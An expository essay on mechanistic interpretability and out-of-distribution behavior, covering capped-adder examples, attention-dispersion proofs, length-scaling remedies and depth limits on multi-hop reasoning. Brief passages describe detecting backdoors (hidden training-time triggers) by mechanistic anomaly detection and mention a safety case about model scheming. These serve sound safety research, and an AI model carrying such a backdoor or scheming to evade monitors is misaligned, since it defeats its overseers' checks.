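# Why the same internal mechanism can behave differently on new inputs, and different mechanisms can behave the same

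## What it means for a mechanism to be the same

A neural network turns an input into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. Programmers don't choose the weights, which are the numbers used in that calculation. Training adjusts them until the outputs are good enough, which produces a working system but no readable account of how it works. Mechanistic interpretability tries to supply that account. Its basic object of study is the mechanism, which *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines as the organization of internal values and operations that together produce a particular behavior. More simply, a mechanism is the internal steps by which a network gets from an input to an output, at some stated level of detail.

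People who test AI models care about mechanisms because a chatbot's users will send requests that its developer didn't test, even if the developer tried a hundred thousand. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) treats every safety evaluation as an inference from observed performance to untested conditions. The inference needs a large enough sample, test inputs that represent those in deployment, and robustness beyond the particular stimuli tested. Outputs alone are weak evidence of that robustness. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) includes the objection that behavioral evaluations of a black-box model cannot, on their own, give the assurance that a high-stakes deployment requires.

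Examining a model's internal mechanisms seems to help predict how it will behave on new inputs. The argument is that if a mechanism produced good behavior on the tested inputs, and the same mechanism is at work on a new input, the model will behave well there too. The new input may be out-of-distribution, meaning that its kind, size or length is absent from the data used to train or test the model.

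Versions of this argument guide research. *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on the theory of AI alignment, gives an early one. Its example is a model that predicts what security cameras will show in a vault with a diamond inside. On trusted examples, the diamond appears on camera because it is there. ARC proposes finding the explanation for that regularity, the "normal reason", and checking on each new input whether it still applies. If a thief swaps in a perfect-looking fake, the cameras still show a diamond, but the normal reason no longer applies because the real diamond is gone.

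Keenan, Leckie and Erfani (2026), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution*, built a working detector along similar lines. They repeatedly make small random changes to a trained model's weights and record how its loss (a numerical measure of error) changes on a new input and on a set of trusted inputs. Losses that rise and fall together indicate that the inputs engage the same internal mechanisms. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, report the strongest form of the underlying belief, which is that researchers commonly assume a model will generalize "if and only if" it has acquired a mechanism that implements a correct algorithm for the task.

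### An adder and a lookup table

Suppose a device adds two whole numbers in two steps. It forms the sum, then replaces any result above 15 with 15, so its output is min(a + b, 15). A tester tries all 136 ordered pairs, zeros included, with a sum of at most 15, and every answer is right. Then someone enters 9 + 8. The device follows the same two steps as before, forming 17 and then replacing it with 15.

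Behavior means what the model does as the task describes it, such as adding correctly or refusing a harmful request. If the device outputs 5 for 2 + 3 and 13 for 6 + 7, it behaves the same way on both inputs, because it adds correctly each time. If f is the device and R(x, y) means "y is an acceptable output for x", the tester knows that R(x, f(x)) holds for every tested x and wants to know whether it holds for a new one. The device adds 6 + 7 correctly but not 9 + 8, so its behavior differs between those inputs.

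A condition is sufficient for a result if the result follows whenever the condition holds. The capped adder shows that having the same mechanism is not sufficient for having the same behavior.

Sameness of mechanism is not necessary for sameness of behavior either, because two devices can behave the same without sharing a mechanism. A second device does no adding. It stores the 136 tested answers in a table, looks up the pair and displays the entry, or a blank if there is none. It agrees with the adder on every tested case. If the maker replaces the blank with a default answer of 15, the table agrees with the capped adder on every pair of whole numbers, including those the capped adder gets wrong.

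Barez and colleagues point out that two trained models with identical outputs may use very different computations. One may rely on features that generalize and the other on a brittle shortcut. Later experiments show networks learning different algorithms for the same task. A single model can also produce the same output in several ways. In one of ARC's examples, a language model writes a scream for a character in a story because the character is either scared or excited.

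The two devices illustrate opposite mistakes a monitor can make. Reporting "familiar mechanism" at 9 + 8 gives false reassurance, and reporting "unfamiliar mechanism" when the table answers 6 + 7 gives a false alarm. Keenan and colleagues tested their detector mainly on backdoors, hidden triggers that an attacker plants in a model during training. On language models it scored above 0.98, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation of triggered inputs from normal ones. That is strong evidence that it can recognize an unfamiliar mechanism, but backdoor tests do not measure whether a familiar mechanism still does its job on a new input.

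The "if and only if" that Huang and colleagues report is plausible because of the word "correct". A mechanism that is correct for all inputs will succeed on new ones. The capped adder is correct for sums up to 15, and a tester who has seen only such sums has no grounds for claiming that it is correct for larger ones.

### The parts of a transformer

Most of the relevant experiments and proofs concern transformers, the kind of network behind current language models. A transformer cuts text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a list of numbers called a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers containing attention heads and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs). At each position in the text, an attention head takes a weighted average of information from other positions. MLPs transform the vector at each position separately.

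The weights in a head's average come from raw scores called logits, one for each position the head can draw on. The softmax function converts these scores into positive weights that sum to one, by raising e to each score and dividing by the total. Logits of 2 and 0 give weights of 0.88 and 0.12. Adding a third position with a logit of 0 lowers the first weight to 0.79, although its own logit is unchanged.

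Heads and MLPs add to a position's vector and leave what is already there in place. After any layer, the vector therefore equals the token's starting vector plus everything that the components have added so far:

h(after layer L) = h(start) + the sum, over layers 1 to L, of (attention output + MLP output)

Researchers call this running sum the residual stream. At the end, the model converts the last position's vector into another set of logits, one for each token that could come next, and softmax turns those into probabilities.

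A circuit is a subset of a network's components and connections that reproduces most of the network's behavior on a task. Researchers often define the task as a dataset and judge a circuit by how much of the model's performance on that dataset it recovers. A circuit found this way describes a mechanism on those inputs, though researchers may hope it also applies to others.

### How an unchanged mechanism can fail

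Every mechanism has an operating range, the set of inputs and internal values on which it does the job that people attribute to it. The capped adder fails at 9 + 8 because a value inside it leaves that range. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in networks built from straight-line pieces, a common design. Such a network approximates a curve with a chain of short segments, concentrated where the training data lie. Beyond the data the chain has no more corners, so the outermost segment continues in a straight line. Suppose a network is trained to square numbers between −1 and 4, and its last segment leaves the true curve at 4 with the curve's own slope of 8. At x = 10 the network gives 64 instead of 100, although nothing inside it has changed. Rocha and colleagues stress that such a fit is already slightly wrong between its training points,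 so a sufficiently fine test might give some warning. Testing the capped adder below its limit would give no warning, because it is exact right up to that limit.

An operation can also receive the wrong input while staying within its range. Suppose the adder gets its numbers from a component that reads only the first twenty characters of a line. If the line is "6 + 7", the adder receives both numbers. If a long gap pushes the 7 past the twentieth character, the adder receives 6 and 0 and correctly returns 6. In a transformer, the attention heads deliver the input, and the softmax example above shows how extra positions can reduce the weight on the one that matters.

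The adder can also receive the right numbers and return the right sum while the display still shows the wrong answer. Suppose a second device writes to the same display, which shows the total of the two outputs. The second device contributes 0 for typed inputs and 3 for handwritten ones, so a handwritten 6 + 7 shows 16 instead of 13. The residual stream is a shared display of this kind. Huang and colleagues allow for this when they study a mechanism, noting that parts of the input that never feed into the mechanism also affect the output to varying degrees.

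Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, may have found a case in trained networks. They trained 270 small transformers to classify strings of parentheses, and all reached at least 99 percent accuracy on familiar kinds of string. On new kinds, some one-layer models judged a string by its first symbol alone. These models cannot have relied on that rule for familiar strings, since it mislabels half the negative examples. Li and colleagues hypothesize that a circuit left over from early training survives in these models, and that the rest of the network suppresses it on familiar strings but not on new ones. Their evidence is indirect. The pattern dominated only in one-layer models trained without weight decay, a penalty that tends to remove unneeded circuits, and other models passed through a similar phase on the way to a better rule.

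We can distinguish these failures by measuring what enters and leaves the mechanism. If a value has left the operating range, the mechanism receives the correct information but produces a wrong result. In a delivery failure, the information is already wrong when it arrives. In outweighing, the mechanism's own result is right but the final answer is wrong. These distinctions depend on where we draw the mechanism's boundary. If we count the reader as part of the adder, the long gap becomes an input outside the larger device's range. If the mechanism is the entire network, nothing outside it can fail to deliver information or outweigh its result.

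### Testing which mechanism is at work

Researchers can test what a component does by ablating it, which means removing its contribution or replacing it with a neutral value, and seeing what changes. The result only shows what the component does on the inputs tested. For example, ablating the cap in the adder changes none of the 136 tested answers, so the cap appears unnecessary. But on 9 + 8, ablating it changes the output from 15 to 17.

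An interchange intervention replaces an internal value on one input with the value it takes on another. For example, the adder forms 13 before the cap when it runs on 6 + 7. We can then run it on 2 + 3 and replace the 5 with that 13. If the output is 13, that location holds the sum. The lookup table would pass much the same test where it holds the retrieved entry, so a swap distinguishes two algorithms only if it targets a value that one of them lacks, such as the carry in a column-by-column adder. The theory of causal abstraction turns this kind of test into formal conditions for matching an algorithm to a network.

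Huang and colleagues used interchange interventions to test whether a model that uses the same mechanism on new inputs also answers them correctly. On five language tasks, they took an algorithm that describes how a model reaches correct answers on familiar inputs and located its key variables inside the network. They then altered the inputs, for example by replacing the dollar sign in price questions with a lira sign, and predicted a correct answer when the model still computed those variables. On average, this ranked right answers above wrong ones better than earlier methods did, by 13.84 percent on the standard score. The presence of the familiar mechanism is therefore useful evidence that the model will answer correctly. However, that evidence is statistical and comes from changes that left the task itself the same, and the capped adder remains a possible exception.

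### Sameness depends on the description

The phrase "the same steps" needs examination, because computer scientists have long had trouble saying when two programs are the same algorithm. Blass, Dershowitz and Gurevich (2008), in *When are two algorithms the same?*, argue that no general definition exists. One of their examples is Euclid's method for finding the largest number that divides two others. For 35 and 10, the modern version divides and keeps the remainder, 5, in one step. Euclid's own version reaches 5 by subtracting 10 three times. Most mathematicians call both "the Euclidean algorithm", but a child who can subtract but not divide can carry out only Euclid's version. Blass and colleagues conclude that any worthwhile notion of sameness serves some particular purpose.

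A later work with the same main title, *When are two algorithms the same?* (2025), describes the two extremes of what could count as sameness. Two programs could be the same whenever they compute the same function, even if one uses a fast method and the other an exhaustive search, or only when their code is identical.

When networks are trained separately, there are more ways to define what counts as the same mechanism. Trott (2025), in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, lists five respects in which circuits might correspond: their function, position, time of appearance during training, relations to other components and place among the weights. Trott then tracked attention heads that attend to the previous token across repeated training runs of four small language models. The heads appeared at about the same point in every run, after roughly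 two billion tokens of text, but their positions varied considerably more.

The capped adder has the same ambiguity. It performs identical steps at 6 + 7 and 9 + 8 if it is described as "form the sum, then take the smaller of it and 15." If the same device is described as "if the sum is at most 15, output it, otherwise output 15," then 9 + 8 takes a branch that no tested input took. A defender of the inference can insist on the description with branches and say that the mechanism did change. That is a fair reply, but in fine enough detail no two inputs share a mechanism, so the inference would never apply. In the coarsest terms, a network with fixed weights runs the same mechanism on every input, including those on which it fails. A useful claim needs a description between these extremes, and its author has to choose it before seeing the new output, because otherwise "same mechanism" could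 just mean that the answer was right.

ARC's "normal reason" is an attempt at such a description. It explains why the output is right, so it includes the conditions for success. For the adder, the explanation would be that the output is correct because the device forms the sum and the sum does not exceed 15. This explanation does not apply to 9 + 8, which exceeds 15, but whenever it does apply, the answer is right. The difficulty is now finding the explanation, because someone has to know about the limit of 15 and no test on smaller sums reveals it. For large networks, ARC concedes that it does not yet have an adequate notion of what an explanation is.

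## What proofs show about attention over longer inputs

Each position added to an attention head's input takes weight from the others, as in the earlier softmax example. Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2025) prove in *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)* that in an ordinary transformer, every weight in the head falls as close to zero as you like if the input is long enough. This happens even if the head put nearly all its weight on one token in every test, and it requires no change to the network's learned parameters.

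### The dispersion lemma

Softmax often includes a temperature θ, a positive number that divides every score. Lowering it concentrates the weight on the top scores. The weight of item k among n items with scores e₁ to eₙ is

weight(k) = exp(e_k/θ) / [exp(e₁/θ) + … + exp(eₙ/θ)]

Suppose every score lies between a minimum m and a maximum M, and call the difference δ = M − m the spread. The numerator is at most exp(M/θ). The denominator has n terms, each at least exp(m/θ), so it is at least n · exp(m/θ). Therefore

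weight(k) ≤ exp(M/θ) / (n · exp(m/θ)) = exp(δ/θ) / n

If δ and θ stay fixed while n grows, this ceiling halves each time the input doubles in length. Veličković and colleagues call this effect dispersion. Attention dilution is dispersion that lowers the weight on the tokens that matter for a task.

With θ = 1 and δ = 5.69, the ceiling is about 296/n, since exp(5.69) is about 296. This value of δ is the average spread that Veličković and colleagues measured across the attention heads of Gemma 2B, a small language model from Google, on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. A relevant token gets the most weight when it has the top score and all the others have the bottom score. Its weight is then 296/(296 + n − 1). That is 0.95 among 16 tokens, so the head selects one token almost cleanly. The weight falls to 0.067 among 4,096 tokens and 0.009 among 32,768, where the other tokens together hold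 99 percent of the weight.

### Why the scores cannot keep pace

The lemma might not apply to a head whose scores spread further apart as the input grew. Veličković and colleagues rule this out for transformers with a finite vocabulary and continuous layers.

A finite vocabulary has finitely many starting vectors, so they fit inside a bounded region. An MLP is a continuous function, so it maps a closed, bounded region to another bounded region. An attention head outputs a weighted average, which is no longer than the longest vector it averages, however many there are. Adding that output to the residual stream gives another bounded vector, since both are bounded. Because the number of layers is fixed, the vectors in every layer stay in a region whose size does not depend on the input length n.

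A head's score is the dot product of two such vectors, a query from the position that gathers information and a key from the position that might supply it. The scores are therefore bounded too, so a single δ holds at every length. Once n exceeds exp(δ/θ)/ε, every attention weight is below ε. This applies to every softmax head that attends over the whole input, at every layer and for any parameters that training could produce.

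A model can avoid this limit if it breaks one of the proof's assumptions. If a head attends only to a fixed window of recent tokens, the number of tokens it attends to, n, stops growing with the input. A model can also replace softmax with a function that can give a token a weight of exactly zero. *Long-Context Generalization with Sparse Attention* (2025) proves that one such function, α-entmax, can keep a constant weight on a fixed number of relevant tokens at any length, provided their scores are far enough above the others. Veličković and colleagues say that the alternatives have so far had less success in large models than the standard transformer.

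### A head trained to find the maximum

To observe dispersion, Veličković and colleagues trained a small network with a single attention head. Each item in a set had a random priority between 0 and 1 and one of ten classes, and the network had to output the class of the highest-priority item. The training sets had 5 to 16 items. They then ran the trained network on larger sets drawn in the same way. The table shows the average accuracy over ten training runs and the accuracy under adaptive temperature, a correction explained below.

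| Items in the set | Standard softmax | Adaptive temperature |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 64 | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| 256 | 81.3% | 82.1% |
| 1,024 | 53.8% | 57.7% |
| 4,096 | 22.6% | 24.9% |
| 16,384 | 12.4% | 14.0% |

Guessing would score 10 percent. On sets of 16 items, the head concentrated its weight on the maximum. With larger sets, the weights moved toward an even spread, as the lemma requires.

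Dilution probably doesn't fully explain the fall in accuracy, because the two highest priorities are also closer together, on average, in larger sets. With n random priorities, the average gap between the highest and the second highest is 1/(n + 1), which is 0.06 for 16 items and 0.00006 for 16,384. A head with no dilution would still have to distinguish between those two items.

Setting the temperature to zero can lower accuracy. At zero, softmax gives all the attention weight to the item with the top score, which prevents dilution but helps only if that item is the right one. Veličković and colleagues prove that a head can widen the spread of its scores only through larger learned weights or larger input vectors. They argue that large learned weights encourage overfitting, which makes a wrong item more likely to get the top score. Suppose a wrong item scores 5.0, the right one 4.9 and fourteen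 others 0. The right item gets an attention weight of 0.45 at a temperature of 1, which later layers can use, but no weight at a temperature of 0.

As a compromise, adaptive temperature measures how evenly the head has spread its weights and lowers the temperature part of the way if they are too even. Veličković and colleagues fitted its formula to examples in which the right item did not have the top score. The method raised accuracy by up to four percentage points without retraining. The gain is statistically significant, but most of the loss in accuracy remains.

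The same formula did not work when added to Gemma 2B at test time, where a single number often spans several tokens. When Veličković and colleagues fine-tuned the model with the formula built in, it did better on nearly all of thirty algorithmic tasks. Some of the exceptions had long inputs, and they suspect that these were longer than the inputs used to fit the formula, which would mean that the correction also works only over a limited range of lengths.

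### When smaller weights change the answer

Whether dilution causes an error depends on what the other tokens contribute. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, show both outcomes on one task, deciding whether a string of 0s and 1s starts with a 1. They set the weights of a small transformer by hand so that its head gives the first symbol a score of c and every other position a score of 0. In one version, the other positions contribute exactly nothing to the head's output. With n positions, including a marker before the string, the output is

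s = ±½ · exp(c) / (exp(c) + n − 1)

with a plus sign if the first symbol is 1 and a minus sign if it is 0. A longer string makes s smaller but never changes its sign. The network is therefore right at every length, although its output probability drifts toward one half. Michael Hahn had proved in 2020 that this loss of confidence is unavoidable for a broad class of transformers, because changing one symbol changes the output by an amount that shrinks like 1/n.

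In the other version, each 1 in the string contributes +½, and each 0 and the marker contribute −½. The output is a weighted vote in which the first symbol has exp(c) votes and everything else has one each. With c = 5, the first symbol has about 148 votes. The network correctly classifies every string of up to 148 symbols but misclassifies a 1 followed by 148 zeros.

Random tests would be unlikely to reveal this until the strings were much longer than the length at which errors become possible. The other votes nearly cancel in a random string, so they outvote the first symbol in about one string in a million at 1,000 symbols and about one in six at 22,000.

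Transformers that Chiang and Cholak trained on this task behaved more like the flawed version. None of the models trained on strings of 10 to 300 symbols reached perfect accuracy on strings of 1,000, and those trained on strings of 10 did hardly better than guessing. Models trained on shorter strings gave less weight to the first symbol. Chiang and Cholak suggest that training makes c only as large as the lengths in the training data require.

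### Scaling the scores with length

They fix this by multiplying every score by log n. A token with a score of c then gets exp(c · log n) = n^c votes instead of exp(c). With c = 1, the first symbol has n votes against n − 1 for all the others combined, so it wins at any length. With this change, models trained on each of the same lengths as before reached perfect accuracy on 1,000 symbols. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, the change made no significant difference when the training and test sentences had similar lengths. When the models trained on sentences of at most 20 tokens and translated longer ones, it raised the BLEU score, a standard measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4.

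The logarithm comes from the form of softmax. If a relevant token leads all the others by a gap g, it holds a weight of at least w only if

g ≥ θ · log[(n − 1) · w / (1 − w)]

At θ = 1, keeping a weight of 0.95 on one item requires a gap of 5.7 among 16 items, 11.3 among 4,096 and 13.3 among 32,768. If the gap is fixed, the weight shrinks as the number of items n grows, but multiplying the gap by log n can prevent this.

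Nakanishi (2025), in *Scalable-Softmax Is Superior for Attention*, reached the same correction by experiment. He trained a language model with 162 million parameters that learned a separate multiplier for each input length up to 1,024 tokens, and found that the multipliers closely followed a logarithmic curve. His Scalable-Softmax therefore multiplies the scores by s · log n, where each head learns its own s. At θ = 1 the lemma's ceiling becomes n^(sδ − 1), which no longer has to fall as n grows. If the top score leads the second by more than 1/s, the top score's weight approaches 1 as the input grows. If the gap between the highest and lowest scores is less than 1/s, the weights still disperse, so a head can still average over the input when no score stands out.

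Nakanishi then tested whether models could retrieve a seven-digit number from a long text. A model trained with Scalable-Softmax did so fairly reliably at about ten times its training length, while the standard model failed beyond short texts. This comparison probably overstates the benefit of Scalable-Softmax somewhat, because Nakanishi changed a setting in how both models encode position before testing, without retraining them, and this change damaged the standard model's performance even on short texts. Swapping in Scalable-Softmax after training helped much less than using it from the start.

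Later theory suggests that log n is not always the right multiplier. *Critical attention scaling in long-context transformers* (2025) derives the square root of log n when attention scores follow a normal distribution, and log n under a geometric model of the tokens. *Scaling Limits of Long-Context Transformers* (2026) derives a power of n when random tokens fall ever closer to the direction of the query.

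Hayase and Karakida (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Critical Scaling of Inverse Temperature in Self-Attention*, trace such disagreements to how many other scores are close to the top score. If the multiplier is too small, the highest-scoring tokens stay mixed together, and if it is too large, nearly all the weight goes to very few of them. Attention can also become too sharp without a multiplier when the input values are unusually large. A multiplier that suits one head's scores may therefore be wrong for another's.

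### Normalization after attention

Another remedy leaves the dilution in place and corrects its effect on the head's output. *Post-Norm can Resharpen Attention* (Zsámboki, Levi and colleagues, 2026) studies a task in which a model must give equal probability to every token that has not yet appeared. The paper analyzes one-layer transformers that attend equally to all positions. Each earlier token lowers its own probability, but averaging divides each token's contribution by the input length s. If the scores of allowed and forbidden tokens differ by more than C on inputs of one and two tokens, then, under a balance condition, the theorem guarantees a difference of only 2C/s at length s. The model still ranks allowed tokens above forbidden ones, but the margin shrinks as the input gets longer.

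A normalization step rescales a vector to a standard size, so placing one after the attention head can undo the division by s. Zsámboki and colleagues reran the maximum-finding task with 100 models and found that normalization after attention gave higher accuracy more consistently and helped more on longer inputs. In tests on two simple formal languages, one form of the method helped on one language up to a length of 460, and otherwise the variants performed about equally.

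Rescaling restores the size of a signal but cannot separate it from other signals. In Chiang and Cholak's first network, where the other positions contribute nothing, normalization can recover the lost confidence. In their second network, it would enlarge the first symbol's contribution and the opposing contributions by the same factor, so the answer would still be wrong. Even in the first network, the recovery is complete only in exact arithmetic. Practical versions of normalization add a small constant to avoid dividing by zero, and Chiang and Cholak found that confidence then still declines as the input gets longer.

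### How large a lead the relevant token needs

In the lemma's best case, every irrelevant token gets the lowest score, but real distractors' scores vary, and a larger set of distractors is more likely to include a high-scoring one. Ghaffari, Fatehi and colleagues (2026) model this in *Context Poisoning as Extreme-Value Attention Interference in Long-Context Language Models*. They assume that one relevant item has a score of at most γ, and that N distractors have independent scores from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The highest distractor score then grows roughly as σ√(2 log N). With σ = 1, that is about 3.0 for 100 distractors and 4.3 for 10,000.

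They assume that when the relevant item's weight is below some threshold ρ, the model's accuracy is no better than a base rate a₀. Then

accuracy ≤ a₀ + (1 − a₀) · Φ[(γ + θ · log((1 − ρ)/ρ)) / σ]^N

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal draw is below x. Since Φ is less than 1, raising it to the power N drives it toward zero. Take σ = 1, a threshold of one half, a base rate of zero and a relevant score of 3. Accuracy can be at most 87 percent with 100 distractors and 26 percent with 1,000, and it is close to zero with 10,000. To keep accuracy high, γ must grow at least as fast as σ√(2 log N).

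That condition is necessary but not sufficient, because the proof uses only the strongest distractor. The others also add to the softmax denominator and dilute the relevant item's weight. With 10,000 distractors and σ = θ = 1, this dilution sets the stricter requirement. The relevant item needs a score of about 9.7 to hold half the weight against all the distractors together, compared with 4.3 to match the strongest one.

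The assumptions hold only approximately. Ghaffari and colleagues tested attention in Gemma 3 4B, a small open model, and rejected the normal distribution at every size. In Llama 3 8B, another open model, the highest standardized distractor scores were still within 7 percent of √(2 log N) at the three sizes tested.

They also stress that N should count only distractors that can compete with the relevant item, which may be far fewer than the tokens in the input. Gemma 3 4B always retrieved a secret code from among up to 400 generic sentences. With 50 distractors, its accuracy fell to 67 percent when one was a decoy worded exactly like the true sentence, and to 33 percent when two were. This is weak evidence of attention failure, because if the sentences differ only in the code, even a perfect reader would have to guess, and would be right half the time with one decoy and a third of the time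 with two.

Another of their tests avoids this problem because the name in each record identifies the right answer. With 300 records in the same format, Claude Sonnet 4 answered 89 percent of questions correctly, compared with 100 percent when the other records were unrelated. The total length was about the same, so the kind of distractor mattered as well as the amount of text.

### The length at which a given model fails

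The theorem proves that weights must eventually disperse, but the length at which this matters depends heavily on the spread δ, which appears in an exponent. Veličković and colleagues measured spreads from 2.28 to 14.78 across the heads of Gemma 2B. For a given spread, the top token gets the most weight when all the others have the lowest score. Even then, a head with the smallest spread gives its top token less than half the weight from 11 tokens on, while a head with the largest spread keeps it above half up to about 2.6 million. With the largest spread in Gemma 7B, 32.74, that limit would be over 160 trillion. These spreads come from one file and could differ on other text. *SharpDraft* (2026), a method for speeding up text generation, accordingly treats the number of tokens and the contrast between their scores as separate influences on attention.

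Veličković and colleagues prove that dispersion must eventually cause errors in a network with one head, because computers store numbers with limited precision. When the network has to find the highest item in a set with one high item and many copies of a low one, the high item's weight shrinks as copies are added. Once that weight is too small for the computer to register, the head's output is the same as for a set containing only low items. The network then gives the same answer to both sets, so at least one answer is wrong. With δ = 5.69 and standard 32-bit arithmetic, the proof guarantees an error only beyond about 2.5 billion items, but the trained maximum-finder was already wrong on almost half its sets at 1,024 items.

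For deep transformers, Veličković and colleagues only sketch the corresponding argument. Residual connections carry each token's information past a dispersed head, so one such head need not cause an error. But if every head that could collect the information has dispersed, Veličković and colleagues argue, no later layer can move it to where it is needed. A tester who knows which head a task relies on can measure the relevant token's lead at one input length and estimate the length at which its weight will fall below one half. This estimate assumes the lead stays the same on longer inputs, and it does not establish how small the weight can get before the network makes errors.

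## What proofs and trained models show about reasoning chains too long for the network's depth

Even if every attention head attends to the right tokens, a network can fail because a question takes more consecutive steps than its layers can perform. "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" takes two lookups, because the network must find Jennifer's instructor, say Robert, before it can find Robert's teacher. A k-hop task is a chain of k such lookups, in which the answer to each is the input to the next. These tasks are useful for studying depth because researchers can lengthen the chain without making each lookup harder.

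An ordinary transformer produces each token in one forward pass, which runs each layer once. If a 12-layer network does one lookup per layer, then on a 13-hop question it makes twelve correct lookups and returns the twelfth person in the chain. It follows the same procedure as on shorter questions but has no layer left for the thirteenth lookup.

A network can cover several hops of a reasoning chain in one layer, because each layer works on every position in the input at once. *Barriers to Discrete Reasoning with Transformers* (Yuan, Sun and colleagues, 2026) instead treats one hop per layer as a general limit that extra width cannot overcome.

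### Pointer doubling

Suppose a prompt lists the facts A→B, B→C, C→D and so on, in order, and ends with a question about where the chain from A leads. In *Limit Analysis for Symbolic Multi-Step Reasoning Tasks*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) work out how far a transformer can follow such a chain in one pass.

In the first layer, the second item of each fact takes in the item before it, so the position of B holds the stretch A→B. In the second layer, the query finds the stretch that starts at A and moves to B. At the same time, the position that holds B→C reads the earlier A→B and joins the two into A→C. Later facts join in the same way, so the stored stretches are now two hops long. In the third layer, the query finds B→D and moves two hops at once, while the stretches double in length again.

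| Layer | Hops the query moves | Total hops completed | Length of stored stretches afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
| 5 | 8 | 15 | 16 |
| 6 | 16 | 31 | 32 |

This technique is pointer doubling. After L layers, the query has completed 2^(L−1) − 1 hops.

Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024), in *Transformers, parallel computation, and logarithmic depth*, reach the same count on the k-hop induction task. In the string "baebcabebdea", the first hop goes from the final a to the previous a and reads the letter after it, which is b. The second hop goes from that b to the b before it and reads the next letter, which is c. They construct a transformer that makes k hops with ⌊log₂ k⌋ + 2 layers, where the brackets mean rounding down. The construction uses five layers for 15 hops and six for 16.

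Training can find a similar procedure. Sanford and colleagues trained transformers with two to six layers on strings of 100 letters and up to 16 hops, and each added layer roughly doubled the number of hops a model could learn. The six-layer model performed well up to 16 hops, the five-layer model up to 8 and the four-layer model up to 4. The trained models' attention patterns corresponded closely to intermediate pointers like those in the construction. The five-layer model's 8 hops are still well below the 15 the construction reaches.

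The order of the facts also matters. A position can read only what comes before it, so in an ordered list a fact can join with the stretch on only one side. If B→C comes after both A→B and C→D, it can join with both at once, forming a three-hop stretch. When the whole list has a favorable order, stretches triple in length in each layer. Tian and colleagues derive a maximum of (3^(L−1) − 1)/2 hops for L layers, which for five layers is 40 instead of 15. Their analysis assumes exact matching and vectors wide enough to hold all the joined facts. They report that a trained three-layer model with wide enough vectors reached the predicted maximum of 4 hops.

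### What the lower bounds assume

A construction shows how many layers are enough, but not whether fewer would also work. To address this, Sanford and colleagues prove that a cluster of computers with limited memory, exchanging messages in rounds, can simulate each transformer layer in a fixed number of rounds. The cluster could therefore use a very shallow network for k-hop questions to distinguish one ring of N points from two rings of N/2 points in few rounds. According to a well-known conjecture, the number of rounds this task requires grows at least in proportion to log N.

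If the conjecture is true, the number of layers must grow at least in proportion to log k. The result also requires that the network's width times its number of heads stays well below k, and that k grows as a fixed power of the input length, no faster than its square root. The conjecture is unproven, and even a proof would not show that five layers are too few for 16 hops, because the result does not specify the constant of proportionality.

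Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, prove a bound for a different kind of task, in which the network has learned the facts in training and the prompt contains only the question. As in the question about Jennifer, the relations come first and the person comes last. The positions that hold the relations cannot use the person's name, so all the information about the relations has to reach the last few tokens through attention heads. Suppose there are L layers with H heads each, and each head passes on d numbers of p bits. The last four tokens then receive at most 4LHdp bits. For some sets of relations, chains of length k give at least (3/2)^k different combined lookups, and telling these apart takes more than k/2 bits. It follows that

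L ≥ k / (8pdH)

The proof assumes that the attention pattern does not depend on which person the question names. Yao and colleagues consider this reasonable because they see no obvious way such dependence would help, but they leave open whether the bound holds without the assumption. The assumption excludes pointer doubling over facts in the prompt, because there the query's attention depends on the item it has reached.

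The bound is also very weak for real networks. The smallest version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, has 12 heads per layer and vectors of 768 numbers. At 16 bits per number, the formula requires a second layer only for chains longer than about 1.2 million hops.

Yao and colleagues mention another argument that does not restrict the network's attention mechanism. It concerns chains in which each step rearranges five objects. Complexity theorists generally conjecture that TC⁰ and NC¹, two classes of shallow circuits, are different. If they are, no fixed number of layers can follow such chains at every length. This argument gives no precise rate at which the number of layers must grow. The proofs therefore support the claim that longer chains need more layers, but none of them gives the length at which a particular network must fail.

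### When a network has not learned the procedure

Yao and colleagues trained 12-layer GPT-2 networks from scratch on facts about 500 invented people and 20 relations, such as "instructor" and "teacher". The training text included every individual fact and a sample of multi-hop questions, and the networks were tested on new questions. They needed 20,000 training questions to learn two hops (50 percent of all possible questions), 200,000 to learn three (25 percent) and 2 million to learn four (12.5 percent). The true minimums could be lower, because the training sizes tried were widely spaced.

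The networks needed so much training data mainly because of the number of combinations of relations. When Yao and colleagues allowed only one relation at each of the first two hops, the networks learned to answer four-hop questions from the original 20,000. Teaching shorter chains first also reduced the number of four-hop questions needed from 2 million to 100,000.

A network trained on 1 million four-hop questions answered 6.3 percent of new ones correctly, while a network of the same design trained on 2 million answered all of them correctly. Both had the same number of layers, so the first had enough layers and failed because it had not learned the procedure. On a smaller set of facts, a 36-layer version of GPT-2 needed as many four-hop training questions as the 12-layer version, so extra depth did not make up for missing data.

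In a preliminary experiment on the smaller set of facts, Yao and colleagues varied only the number of layers. Shallow networks failed even with amounts of data that had been enough for the 12-layer network to learn each task.

| Layers | 2-hop accuracy | 3-hop accuracy | 4-hop accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 13% | 25% |
| 3 | 96% | 55% | 38% |
| 4 | 97% | 100% | 83% |
| 5 | 100% | 100% | 95% |

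Accuracy above 90 percent required about one more layer for each extra hop. Yao and colleagues found results that fit this pattern when they replaced a 12-layer network's internal values with values from a question that differed in one intermediate person. Changing the first person mattered most in the first layer, the second mainly in the second and third layers, and later people in deeper layers. This network looked up the people one after another, without doubling.

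### When the layers run out

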